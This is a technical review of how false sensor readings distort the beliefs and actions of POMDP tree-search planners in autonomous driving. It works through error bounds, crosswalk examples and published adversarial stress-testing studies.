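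Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, prove more generally that a prediction step shrinks the relative entropy between two beliefs by at least a fixed fraction, which they call the mixing rate. For a two-valued state that flips with probability δ, the mixing rate is 2δ, or 10% per step in the crosswalk example. If the planner also adds a new error of at most ε at every step, the expected total error stays below ε divided by the mixing rate, here 10ε. The effect of an isolated false reading fades in the same way, because later steps correct the wrong belief it leaves behind.

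Boyen and Koller bound the total error on average, over readings that occur as often as the model predicts. They warn that the error can be large after a very unlikely sequence of readings. An attacker can choose such a sequence, so the bound does not limit the error during an attack. The prediction step brings any two beliefs closer together, however far apart they are, and continues to do so after the attack ends.

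The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of road users grows. For N independent two-valued states, the mixing rate of the joint belief is at most (4δ)^(N/2), which is about 0.03% per step for ten pedestrians with δ at 0.05. The rate is this low because it covers the worst case, in which the two beliefs disagree about all ten pedestrians and every pedestrian's state has to change before the beliefs overlap. If the planner keeps a separate belief for each road user and they move independently, the rate is that of the slowest-mixing one. Boyen and Koller suggest separate beliefs for cars on a freeway.

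Correct readings after a false one speed up the recovery. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, call a filter stable if different starting beliefs lead to nearly the same belief over time. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) restates a theorem about when this happens. If the observations are informative enough, a belief computed from only the most recent actions and observations is close to the one computed from the whole history. A false reading from before those recent steps then has little influence, provided that the later readings were correct.

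The required window length depends on the sensor. Let g be the fraction of the difference between two beliefs that remains in the observations they predict. It is 0.7 for the crosswalk sensor and 0 for a sensor that reports coin tosses. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) constructs a case with a weak sensor and a state that never changes, in which the expected difference between the beliefs after t steps is at least a constant times exp(−16g²t). Halving g can therefore make recovery take four times as long. Dobson and colleagues use a different measure of how informative the sensor is, and give an example in which recovery time grows in proportion to the number of states.

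These theorems concern exact belief updates. With particles, the prediction step can restore a missing state only if the simulator can produce it. With a 5% chance of change, a set of 30 "clear" particles gains one or two "occupied" ones at the next step, so the pedestrian is missing from the belief only briefly. But if the model treats a quantity as fixed, such as another driver's preferred speed, the simulator never produces a value that the particles have lost.

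### Random readings and opposite readings

Whether the effects of false readings add up depends on the pattern of those readings. If the state is fixed and a fraction f of the readings that reach the planner are correct, the log odds of the true state change on average by (2f − 1) · log(q / (1 − q)) per reading, where q is the assumed accuracy. When f is 0.85, the belief moves towards the true state. When f is 0.5, it has no average drift. When f is 0, it moves towards the false state as fast as it would move towards the true one if every reading were correct.

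A lens fault that always reports "clear" belongs to the last group whenever the crosswalk is occupied. At ten readings a second, it lowers the belief that the crosswalk is occupied from 0.5 to 0.00017 in half a second. The attacker who turns half of all "occupied" readings into "clear" leaves 42.5% of readings correct when the crosswalk is occupied, just low enough for the belief to drift slowly in the wrong direction.

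Random readings mostly cause delay at first. Zhang and Zhu calculate this delay for an agent that starts from an even belief and stops listening once one side has two more readings than the other. If the readings are uncorrupted and correct 85% of the time, the chance that the agent is still undecided is 25.5% after two readings and 6.5% after four. With random readings, it is 50% and 25%. Random readings also made the agent listen longer in their experiments, whereas consistently reversed readings quickly led it to the wrong answer.

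However, random readings soon move a belief away from 0.5. The planner still multiplies or divides the odds by 5.67 after each reading, so it treats a chance run of one kind as evidence. After ten random readings about a fixed state, the two kinds are exactly balanced only about 25% of the time. Otherwise the planner assigns one state a probability of at least 0.97, and in half of those cases it is the wrong state. A transition model that keeps pulling the belief back towards 0.5 makes this false certainty less frequent.

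When false readings are isolated, gathering more evidence before acting helps. Taioli and colleagues also tested a version of their robot that combines detections over time and stops only when the probability of one location passes a threshold. With the real detector, this change alone raised success from 40% to 49% and reduced false stops by about 32%, but the average successful search lengthened from 41 steps to 49. These were ordinary detector errors, and the robot had time to take a second look.

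### Annealed importance resampling

Even an accurate observation can make a particle filter fail. The standard filter moves its particles with the transition model before it uses the observation to weight them. If a very precise observation places a car where there are few particles, nearly all the particles receive negligible weight. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Adaptation via Annealed Importance Resampling for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, try to prevent this by introducing the observation gradually. They write in the published abstract that the problem is worst with noisy observations, but their explanation in the paper concerns highly informative ones, which concentrate the belief in a small region.

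Their planner, AIROAS, raises the probability of the observation to a power β that grows from near 0 to 1 in up to 100 steps. At β = 0.5, for instance, a reading of "clear" at the crosswalk would have divided the odds by 2.4 instead of 5.67. Each step has three parts:

- The planner reweights the particles for the small increase in β, and stops early if the weights are already even enough.
- Otherwise it resamples them.
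- It then shifts each particle at random, by a larger amount if the particle lies far from the observation, and keeps or rejects the new state according to a formula that favours a better fit.

The random shifts add new states to the set, which ordinary resampling cannot do. AIROAS applies the procedure to each belief in its search tree before expanding it. Most of those beliefs follow simulated observations, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about the root belief after a real observation.

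Zhang, Luo and colleagues compared AIROAS with four other planners on six versions of standard benchmark problems, and AIROAS had the highest average return on all six. The closest competitor was AdaOPS, which adapts the number of particles, whereas AIROAS moves them. On the largest problem, in which a robot samples rocks on a 15 × 15 grid, AIROAS scored 20.2 and AdaOPS 19.1, with standard errors of 0.5 and 0.6. In a game of finding and tagging an opponent with laser sensors, they scored −12.9 and −13.4, with standard errors of 1.2 and 0.7. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe the results as significantly superior in their abstract, but none of the six leads over AdaOPS reaches twice the standard error of the difference. The AIROAS scores also come from the best of several settings for each problem. POMCP scored much lower, 8.2 on the rock problem, but it differs from AIROAS in its search as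 well as in its particles.

In a separate test of the resampling step, Zhang, Luo and colleagues ran AIROAS with and without it on a problem in which the agent can measure its position well only in a lit area. They used 100 to 2,000 particles. The advantage from resampling grew with the number of particles, whereas one would expect it to shrink if resampling worked mainly by making up for having too few particles. AIROAS also had up to five seconds per decision, whereas Hi-Drive replans about ten times a second.

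None of these tests included an attacker or a faulty sensor. The method brings the particles closer to the belief that Bayes' rule gives for the reading received, and if the reading is false, that belief is wrong too. The shifting step could make the error worse, because its acceptance formula, as printed, compares how well the old and new states fit the observation but leaves out how likely they are under the transition model. A false position reading could therefore move particles to places a real car would never have reached.

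## Why does the search turn a wrong belief into a wrong action?

After two false "clear" readings at an occupied crosswalk, the planner assigns "occupied" a probability of 0.030. Suppose it must choose between going and braking. POMCP starts about 97 of every 100 simulations with an empty crosswalk, where the reward for going is 10, and about three with a pedestrian on it, where the reward is −100. The average reward is about 6.7 for going and 0 for braking, so the car goes. After two correct readings, the probability would have been 0.970 and the average reward for going about −96.7.

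The search cannot detect the mistake, because the observations in the tree come from Silver and Veness's simulator and not from the car's sensors.

### More simulations from the same belief

A short search sometimes reaches the safe answer by luck. If the planner simulates going only 10 times, there is a 26% chance that at least one simulation starts with a pedestrian on the crosswalk. One is enough to pull the average below zero and make the car brake. With 100 simulations of going, the average falls below zero only if at least 10 start with a pedestrian, which happens in about one search in a thousand. Extra computing time removes lucky errors as well as harmful ones, so here it makes the car more likely to drive into the pedestrian.

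*Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) calculates how fast the estimates improve. Earlier convergence proofs for POMCP describe what happens as the number of simulations grows without limit, but a car has to stop searching after a fraction of a second. The calculation is difficult because the returns from an action depend on choices deeper in the tree, which change as the search goes on, so the returns are not independent samples.

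To get a guarantee, Kong and Indelman replace POMCP's logarithmic exploration bonus with one built from powers of the visit counts. In their default version, the bonus for action a after history h is proportional to N(h)^(1/4) / √N(ha). Let V̂ₙ(b₀) be the average return of n simulations from the root belief b₀, and V\*(b₀) the value of acting optimally from that belief. For any z of at least 1, they prove that

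P( V̂ₙ(b₀) − V\*(b₀) ≥ z / n^(1−η) ) ≤ β z^(−ξ)

and the same limit holds for errors in the other direction. With η at its default of 1/2, halving the error at the same confidence takes four times as many simulations. The constant β depends, among other things, on the number of actions, the depth of the tree and the gap in value between the best action and the next best.

The theorem takes b₀ as given, and both values in the formula are values at b₀. The guarantee therefore applies to the estimate of 6.7 at the crosswalk just as it would to −96.7. Kong and Indelman mostly take b₀ to be the planner's set of particles and leave the extension to exact beliefs for later work. If the particle set has lost every state with a pedestrian, the estimate for going converges to 10.

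The theorem also requires a fixed planning horizon, bounded rewards and a minimum probability for every observation that can occur. For continuous observations, Kong and Indelman group nearby readings into cells. The grouping adds a second error term, which shrinks as the number of cells grows, and requires beliefs and values to change smoothly with the reading. On a one-dimensional problem, their planner had an average return of 6.04, and POMCPOW had 6.09. After 5,000 simulations, the theorem limited the error to about 2.0 with 90% confidence. This limit is a third of the average return, so the guarantee is loose even when the belief is correct.

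### A limit on the loss

How much can a planner lose by acting optimally for the wrong belief? A conditional plan fixes the first action and then an action for every sequence of observations that might follow. If plan π has an expected return of V(π, s) when the true state is s, its value under belief b is

V(π, b) = Σₛ b(s) V(π, s)

MIT (2026) gives this rule in its course notes. The rule is linear in the belief because a different belief changes only the weights b(s), not the returns from each state.

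Let b be the belief after correct readings and w the wrong belief, and let π_b and π_w be the best plans for each. The planner follows π_w, and its loss, measured under b, is V(π_b, b) − V(π_w, b). Adding and subtracting the value of each plan under w splits the loss into three parts:

[V(π_b, b) − V(π_b, w)] + [V(π_b, w) − V(π_w, w)] + [V(π_w, w) − V(π_w, b)]

The middle part is never positive, because π_w is the best plan for w. Each of the other two compares the values of a single plan under the two beliefs. The total variation distance d = ½ Σₛ |b(s) − w(s)| is the amount of probability that has to move between states to turn one belief into the other. Moving it can change a plan's value by at most d times the difference between the highest and lowest values, V_max and V_min, that any plan can have from any state. Together the two parts therefore give

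loss ≤ 2 × (V_max − V_min) × d

At the crosswalk, the values range from −100 to 10 and the beliefs 0.970 and 0.030 differ by 0.94, so the loss is at most about 207. The actual loss is 96.7. Braking earns 0 in either state, so the three parts of the loss are 0, −6.7 and 103.4.

The factor of 2 is necessary in general. In the original tiger problem with two doors, suppose the agent has to open a door without listening again. Correct readings would have made it certain where the tiger is, but its belief is evenly split. Both doors have the same expected value under that belief, and if the agent opens the wrong one, it loses 110 relative to opening the other, which is exactly 2 × 110 × 0.5.

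For driving, the limit is often too loose to be reassuring. Cai and Hsu's model has a collision penalty of 36,500 at top speed, so a distance of only 0.001 between the beliefs allows a loss of 73. If the search chooses a plan that falls short of the best one for w by ε, the limit rises by ε. More simulations can reduce ε, but not the rest of the limit.

### Later readings must be correct

The limit holds only if the sensor behaves as modelled from now on, because the returns V(π, s) include the probabilities of future observations. Replanning after each reading makes no difference in principle, because the best plan for w already specifies what an exact planner starting from w would do after every later reading.

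Suppose the car can take one more reading without penalty. When the probability of "occupied" is 0.030, reading again and going only if the result is "clear" has an expected value of about 7.8, compared with 6.7 for going at once, so the car waits. If the third reading is a correct "occupied", the probability rises to 0.15 and the car brakes, so the attacker now needs three false readings in a row to make the car go.

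With someone on the crosswalk, this plan is worth −15 if the sensor is right 85% of the time, and the limit on the loss uses that figure. If the attacker falsifies the third reading too, the plan earns −100.

### Small shifts in position

Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*, study the same problem with costs instead of rewards. They ask whether a slight change in the starting belief changes the best achievable cost only slightly, and separately whether a policy designed for a slightly wrong belief performs nearly as well as the best one. The change in the best achievable value can be very different from the loss caused by acting on a wrong belief. At the crosswalk, the best achievable value falls only from 6.7 at a probability of 0.030 to 0 at 0.970, but acting on the wrong belief loses 96.7.

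Kara and Yüksel show that, under mild conditions, the best cost changes continuously with the belief when the change in belief is measured by total variation. This distance ignores how far apart two positions are, so it can overstate small position errors. If the planner is certain that a cyclist is at one exact point, moving that point by half a metre gives the largest possible distance, d = 1, the same as moving her to another street.

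The half metre is a small change when measured by how far the probability moves, but one of Kara and Yüksel's examples shows that such a change can still do harm. An object is at position 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the sensor reports its true position half the time and 0 otherwise. A reading of 0 is ambiguous, and the best estimate after it is 1/3. If the estimator wrongly assumes that the positions are 0.001 and 1, it treats every reading of 0 as a sensor failure and guesses about 1/2. Its expected squared error on the real problem is about 3/16, while the best possible is 1/6. Making the shift even smaller does not close this gap.

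Kara and Yüksel recover the guarantee by adding assumptions about the sensor. Whether small position errors lead to small losses therefore depends on the sensor model, so a planner's designer would have to check this for each sensor model.

### Needless stops

False "occupied" readings have the opposite effect. If the crosswalk is clear and the attacker sends two false readings, the planner assigns going a value of −96.7, so the car stays where it is. With two correct readings, the value would have been 6.7. The table compares the outcomes when the car must choose after two readings, starting from a belief that the crosswalk is equally likely to be clear or occupied.

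| Crosswalk | Readings received | Planner's p | Planner's value for "go" | Value after two correct readings | Action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied | Two false "clear" | 0.030 | 6.7 | −96.7 | Go | 96.7 |
| Occupied | One false, one correct | 0.5 | −45 | −96.7 | Brake | 0 |
| Clear | Two false "occupied" | 0.970 | −96.7 | 6.7 | Brake | 6.7 |
| Clear | One false, one correct | 0.5 | −45 | 6.7 | Brake | 6.7 |

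The attacker needs two false readings to send the car into a pedestrian but only one to stop it on an empty road. This difference comes from the large collision penalty, which protects pedestrians by making the planner brake unless it is nearly sure that the crosswalk is clear.

The loss of 6.7 probably understates the harm of a needless stop, because the example has no car following and no penalty for braking hard or blocking the road.

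### Dangers that the sample misses

A correct belief can also lead to a wrong action if the planner samples too few states from it. If the penalty in the crosswalk example were 36,500 instead of 100, and the probability of a pedestrian were 0.001, going would be worth about −26.5, so the car should brake. But if DESPOT draws 500 scenarios, the number that Ye and colleagues found sufficient for some very large problems, the chance that none contains the pedestrian is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. In those searches, the planner estimates that going is worth 10, and the car goes. In the other 39%, at least one scenario contains the pedestrian, and one is enough to make the car brake.

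A POMCP planner with 500 particles at the root has the same problem. It may run 100,000 simulations, but they all start from the same 500 states.

*LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) addresses this with importance sampling. The LEADER planner, which extends DESPOT, draws its start states from a second distribution q that gives more weight to dangerous possibilities. It then multiplies each simulated return by b(s)/q(s), the state's probability under the belief b divided by its probability under q. A state that is ten times as likely under q as under b therefore counts a tenth as much each time it is drawn, and the average is still an unbiased estimate of the value under b.

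In theory, the estimate varies least when q(s) is proportional to b(s) times the size of the return from s. For going at the crosswalk, this would put a pedestrian in about 79% of the scenarios instead of 0.1%, so practically every search would include one. Each scenario with a pedestrian would get a weight of about 0.0013, and the estimate would again be −26.5.

Nobody knows the returns in advance in real traffic, so LEADER trains a neural network to produce q from the current belief and observation. The hidden states are the routes that the 20 nearest road users intend to take. The network is trained against the planner. It learns to produce the q that gives the planner the lowest value, while the planner searches for the best policy for that q. A second network learns to predict the planner's value, which lets the first one train by gradient descent. In one scene from Danesh and colleagues,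 a car beside the self-driving one is more likely to merge right, but it would cut across if it merged left. The network puts more weight on the left merge, and the planner slows down.

Danesh and colleagues tested LEADER in simulated dense traffic on a highway in Singapore, a square in Addis Ababa and a roundabout in Swindon. Across 400 runs with new routes and crowds, LEADER had 0.007 collisions per 1,000 time steps. DESPOT had 0.014 when it sampled all intentions equally and 0.016 when it gave more weight to those with a shorter time to collision. LEADER also travelled farther, so its lower collision rate did not come from timid driving. The comparison did not include a version of DESPOT that samples intentions in proportion to the belief, so it doesn't show how much LEADER gains over ordinary sampling. LEADER needed about 19 hours of training, with 12 planners running in parallel, to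 overtake the better DESPOT version.

LEADER cannot repair a false belief, because it weights the sampled scenarios so that its value estimates still follow b. If false readings have lowered the probability of a pedestrian to 0.030, the estimated value of going will still be 6.7 even if the network puts a pedestrian in half the scenarios. A state with zero probability in b also has zero weight. LEADER's belief also covers only intentions. Danesh and colleagues treat the observed positions and speeds as exact and leave out hidden road users, which they list as a limitation. Their reason is that perception errors often have "a secondary influence on decision-making". A false observation could therefore give the planner a wrong position and also distort the intentions that it infers from the movement.

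Unlike the rewards in the crosswalk example, LEADER's include a penalty for standing still. The penalty is 1 point for each time step of a third of a second at zero speed, so a needless ten-second stop adds up to 30 points. The penalty for a collision at 6 metres per second is 730 points.

### An experiment with false observations

Zhang and Zhu tested the whole sequence from false reading to wrong action in *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP* (2020). They put a rule, which they call a deceptive kernel, between the sensor and the agent, and compared three versions:

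- Prob lets a correct observation through with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a false one.
- Rand ignores the real observation and delivers one at random.
- Oppo always delivers a false observation.

None of these kernels is timed to a critical moment or depends on the agent's current belief, so they are weaker in that respect than the attackers in the driving studies.

The first test used a version of the tiger problem with a reward of 10 for the right door, a penalty of 20 for the wrong one and a penalty of 1 each time the agent listens. The agent chose actions from a learned value function that is linear in the belief, without searching a tree. The sensor was right 85% of the time on its own, 60% with Prob, 50% with Rand and 0% with Oppo.

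Without a kernel, the agent opened the safe door in 895 of 1,000 runs. This fell to 623 with Prob, 488 with Rand and 0 with Oppo, and the average discounted return fell from 4.42 to −2.91, −7.61 and −19.50, respectively. With Oppo, the agent listened 1.28 times on average, about as often as without a kernel, and then opened the door with the tiger. With Rand, it listened 5.20 times on average and opened neither door in 33 runs, in most cases presumably because it was still undecided after 50 steps. Opening a door without listening would have earned −5 on average, which is better than the agent did with Rand's random readings.

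The second test used POMCP on RockSample, in which a rover crosses a grid with eight rocks at known positions. Each rock is good or bad, and the rover can check any rock from a distance with a sensor that becomes more accurate as the rover gets closer. The rover can then drive to a rock and sample it, or leave the grid through an exit. Prob multiplied the probability of a correct reading by 0.8. Zhang and Zhu ran 500 episodes in each setting.

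| Average per run | No kernel | Prob | Rand | Oppo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted return | 15.26 | 13.78 | 8.93 | 5.68 |
| Undiscounted return | 23.42 | 21.34 | 15.68 | 10.04 |
| Rocks sampled | 1.34 | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Checks | 4.37 | 4.50 | 5.74 | 5.57 |
| Steps | 14.21 | 13.88 | 14.65 | 12.86 |

The discounted return fell by 10% with Prob, 41% with Rand and 63% with Oppo. Most of this drop was reward the rover failed to collect. The usual rewards, listed in the documentation of H2R's *problems.rocksample package*, are 10 for a good rock, −10 for a bad one and 10 for reaching the exit. The undiscounted returns fit these values closely if nearly every sampled rock was good. Without a kernel, for example, 1.34 good rocks and the exit would earn 23.4. With Oppo, the rover earned about 10, the reward for the exit alone, and its path was close to the fastest way out.

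Zhang and Zhu also traced individual false readings to later mistakes. With Rand, 513 altered readings came before the rover visited a good rock and left it unsampled, and 8 came before it sampled a bad one. With Oppo, the numbers were 1,134 and 0. Several readings can concern the same rock. Among altered readings about rocks that the rover later visited, 51% preceded a mistake with Prob, 76% with Rand and 98% with Oppo. Prob left most readings intact, which probably explains why the rover so often recovered from a false one.

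With random readings, the rover made 31% more checks than without a kernel. Zhang and Zhu suggest that conflicting readings kept the rover's certainty low, so another check still seemed worthwhile during the search. They also report, without giving figures, that more simulations and larger particle sets had very little effect on returns or decisions. This would be expected if the search was already accurate for a wrong belief, but the planner may simply have had enough simulations from the start.

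### Was the planner's own model altered too?

A clean test would falsify only the observations, not the planner's simulator or belief update. In the tiger problem, Zhang and Zhu trained the value function separately under each kernel, so the agent had a chance to adapt. Yet under the Oppo kernel, whose observations are always wrong, it opened the wrong door in 999 of 1,000 runs. A sensor that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, and an agent whose belief update allowed for this would have chosen the other door. The belief update therefore seems to have used the original 85% accuracy.

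The evidence for RockSample is mixed. In a further experiment, Zhang and Zhu gave the agent 1 point for every altered observation. With Rand, the number of checks rose from 5.47 to 36.14 per run. POMCP chooses actions by their simulated returns and does not learn from the rewards it collects while acting, so it could hardly have come to prefer checking unless its simulator also included the extra point. This suggests that the simulator contained the kernel.

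Zhang and Zhu cite the software library published in *POMDPy* (Emami, Hamlet and Crane, 2015). Its single Model class generates the states, observations and rewards and also defines the particle filter's update. A kernel placed in that class could easily change the planner's model by accident, along with the real observations.

Other results don't fit this explanation. If the simulator had made every reading random, checks would have given the rover no information, and it would have had no reason to make more of them. The rover also never sampled with Oppo, which is puzzling because a planner with an intact model should have driven to some bad rocks that the sensor reported as good, and one that fully allowed for the reversal should have found the good ones. Perhaps the kernel affected only part of the planner, but Zhang and Zhu don't describe how they applied it.

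The study therefore shows only that false observations made agents act worse in two small, discrete problems, and that readings that were always false did more damage than random ones. The size of the effect on POMCP is uncertain, because the planner may have searched with an altered model. The software adds further doubt, because Emami and colleagues' RockSample does not, by their own account, fully match the version in Silver and Veness's paper, and in their own tests the learned tiger agent did no better than one that plans a single step ahead.

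Zhang and Zhu did not test a defence or a driving task. The rover could avoid harm by ignoring the rocks and heading for the exit, whereas a car that receives a false "clear" observation may drive into a pedestrian.

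## What have tests of driving planners with false observations found?

A short search in October 2026 found no published observation attack on a POMDP tree-search planner in traffic or robot navigation. The nearest case is still Zhang and Zhu's rover, which crosses a small grid. Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2023) built such a planner for merging into moving traffic, which solves a POMDP online with Monte Carlo tree search. Their model includes imperfect sensor measurements, but only as noise that the planner expects.

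The navigation attacks that the search found target learned policies. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) alters what each agent in a group observes at every step. *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* uses Bayesian optimisation to look for the most harmful changes to observations, without needing access to the policy's internals.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tested one of these attacks on a small physical robot car driving segments of an indoor track. The attacker trained a copy of the car's controller on recorded runs and used it to choose how to alter the observations. The car left the track in 17 of 19 segments under attack, in none of 5 with random noise of the same maximum size, and in none of 20 without interference. The random-noise sample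 is very small. Even if the true failure rate with noise were 45%, the car would stay on the track in all five segments about 5% of the time.

Five other studies test systems that are more like the planners described here, because these systems plan from the positions of other road users or from a belief about them.

### The likeliest collision at a crosswalk

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at about 11 metres per second. The car uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets its acceleration from the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. The paper's version treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle. A tracker smooths the sensor readings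 before the car uses them.

At every step, the tester chooses each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in that pedestrian's measured position and speed. The search receives a penalty for each disturbance, with larger penalties for less likely ones, and a very large penalty if the run ends without a collision. Koren and colleagues compared two search methods for the tester, Monte Carlo tree search and deep reinforcement learning, while the car followed a fixed rule.

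Both methods found collisions in all three scenarios. Reinforcement learning found more likely ones, with hardly any sensor noise, because causing a crash by changing the pedestrian's path incurred a smaller penalty. In one scenario, the car hit a pedestrian who simply kept walking. It did not respond to her until she stepped into the road, and then it had too little time to brake. The total penalty for this collision was 1.7, compared with 62 and 52 in the other scenarios, where Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian. The clearest fault they found was therefore in the driving rule, which failed even with nearly correct sensor readings.

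Koren and colleagues' scoring formula may also have influenced this result. It gives each disturbance a penalty of log(1 + M), where M is the disturbance's distance from the average in standard deviations. Ten disturbances with M = 1 receive a total penalty of 6.9, while a single one with M = 10 receives only 2.4, even though the single large disturbance is far less likely under the Gaussian model they assume. The formula therefore discourages small sensor errors that persist over many steps, which can gradually make a belief inaccurate.

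### Small errors in high-quality detections

A planner can crash even when its detections look excellent. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for such cases in the CARLA simulator. They tested an optimisation-based planner on an overtaking manoeuvre, a left turn and a right turn, and an IDM planner on two lane-following tasks. Both planners received their input through a Kalman filter, a tracker that predicts where each vehicle will be and corrects the prediction with each new detection. If a vehicle disappeared from the detections, the filter kept tracking it for one second.

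The search could shift a vehicle's position, rotate it or remove it from a frame, but it could not add phantom vehicles. Sadeghi and colleagues first adjusted the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors produced no collision in any scenario. They then searched for an attack in three steps:

1. Hide one vehicle at a time for the whole run, and continue with those whose absence causes a collision.
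2. Shorten the period of hiding, by repeatedly halving the interval in which its start or end must lie, until it is barely long enough to cause a collision.
3. Restore some of the missing detections at random, with small errors in position and orientation. Keep the change if the detections score better on a standard quality measure and the car still crashes.

In the left turn, the second step left 48 of 378 detections missing. The third reduced this to 1 of 384, with an average position error of 12 centimetres in the detections that remained. The overtaking attack needed 2 missing detections out of 341 and an average error of 21 centimetres, and the right turn needed 6 out of 813 and 14 centimetres. Lane following was harder to attack, with 63 of 473 detections missing and an average error of 55 centimetres. (The text of the study gives much lower percentages for missed detections than its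 own counts imply.)

Most of these attacks had quality scores above the 99th percentile of a modern detector's results on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving. The score averages over all vehicles and moments, but the attacks placed their errors on the one vehicle that mattered, when it was close. The tracker keeps a missing vehicle for a second, so the single missed detection in the left turn probably did little harm by itself. Sadeghi and colleagues noticed that some attacks misled the tracker by moving the false positions step by step over successive frames.

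Sadeghi and colleagues also added random errors to the successful attacks. The share that still caused a crash fell quickly, while the quality of the detections stayed high. A real detector would therefore have to produce a specific combination of errors to cause the same crash by accident. But there may be many such combinations, and they could not calculate the total probability. They say they cannot show whether it is above or below a given safety threshold.

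### Errors that imitate a real detector

Accidental failures depend on the errors that detectors make. Sadeghi and colleagues used an error model that treats each vehicle separately and leaves out phantoms. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, trained a neural network to imitate the errors of three camera-based detectors across a whole scene. These errors are not independent. For example, camera-based detectors often report one car several times at different distances along the same line of sight.

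Hanselmann and colleagues also tried a simple alternative to EMPERROR, with Gaussian errors of fixed size and random missed detections. They measured how much each model's position errors differed from those of a detector called DETR3D, with zero meaning a perfect match. The Gaussian model scored 0.479 and EMPERROR 0.053. The POMDP planner Hi-Drive also uses Gaussian noise in its observation model, so it may misrepresent a camera detector's errors even without an attacker.

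EMPERROR generates an error pattern from 32 random numbers per object. To find a harmful pattern, the search adjusts these numbers by gradient ascent so that the planned path moves closer to another object. It keeps each number within κ standard deviations of its mean and penalises unlikely patterns.

The tested planner is a neural network trained to imitate human drivers. It plans the next three seconds from the current detections, a map, its own speed and a navigation command, with no memory of earlier frames. The test counts a collision if the planned path crosses the recorded position of another object. The car never drives the path, so the planner has no chance to correct the error by replanning from the next frame.

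| Detector imitated | Collisions with typical errors | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The abstract's "up to 85 %" is the relative increase in the share of scenes with a collision for BEVFormer, from 3.36% to 6.20%. Even with the loosest limit, the search failed to cause a collision in about 94% of scenes. The successful attacks mostly changed the car's speed by making it brake suddenly or accelerate in stationary traffic.

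The results at κ = 1 are the most worrying for ordinary driving because errors of ordinary size were enough to raise the collision rate by 20% to 33%. A random draw of 32 independent numbers typically lies about √32, or 5.7, standard deviations from the average when all 32 are taken together, and at κ = 1 no attack can go farther than that for any one object. At κ = 3 the limit is three times as large, but Hanselmann and colleagues report that the errors in successful attacks were no larger than those of the real detector.

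### A commercial truck planner

Noisy observations can cause far fewer crashes with a commercial planner than with a research model. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) compared the two in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front of a truck. With random noise on that vehicle's perceived position, the research model, called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), crashed in 40.1% of runs, and the commercial planner crashed in none of 2,000. Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, helped to fund the study and employs three of its authors.

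The noise is Gaussian. Its standard deviation is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance along the road, and 0.2 metres plus about 0.6% of the distance across it. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres. Warner and colleagues chose these values as an upper limit that the truck's sensors should meet, and did not measure the real errors.

Two methods have caused collisions by adding noise to a planner's observations. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning agent learned to add noise over 1,000 runs, then caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 new runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on noise sequences, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, and retrains the model on them. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs.

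The 94.6% measures how well the agent learned to cause crashes, not how often the truck would crash in use. The agent's noise sequences were extremely unlikely, with an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion method. Warner and colleagues describe the diffusion method's failures as about as likely as ordinary random noise. But they add up the log-probability of a failed run only until the collision, and that of a random run until the end of the simulation, which makes the failures look more likely. Even if each failure were as likely as a typical random sequence, there could be so few failures that random testing would almost never produce one. With no collisions in 2,000 random runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.15%.

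To avoid four of the nine diffusion collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. They also counted ten near misses.

To find what the collisions had in common, Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis, which summarises many sequences by a few typical shapes, to extract the main patterns from the stress-testing agent's noise. These patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The trained agent also caused a collision in all 200 runs in which they moved the cut-in point 5 metres closer or farther away. This attack is much more robust than those of Sadeghi and colleagues, which often stopped working after small random changes. Warner and colleagues also found that a collision required a leftward bias in the perceived position. An attacker or a badly calibrated sensor could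 maintain such a bias more easily than a precise sequence of errors, though the simulated agent learned its sequences by practising against the truck's software.

### Working backwards from a collision

*Backward Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Yildiz, Yel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a collision and searches backwards in time for beliefs that can lead to it, whatever produced those beliefs. Of the five methods, this one comes closest to the problem of a corrupted root belief.

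The tested policy is computed in advance and consists of a set of alpha vectors. Each vector lists the expected return of one plan from every possible state. The policy follows the plan with the highest expected return under the current belief.

1. It starts from a final belief in which a collision is certain.
2. It draws an observation that the car might have received just before reaching this belief, favouring those that the sensor model makes likely.
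3. It chooses the action that the car might have taken, using a confidence bound like POMCP's, with the probability of a collision in place of the return.
4. It solves a linear program for the earlier belief. In this belief, the policy must prefer the chosen action, the observation must have at least a minimum probability z, and the Bayes update must come as close as possible to the later belief.
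5. The linear program usually has many solutions, which form a region with flat sides and corners. The search finds the corners and draws a random mixture of them, which gives it one earlier belief.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 from that belief until it has gone back far enough.

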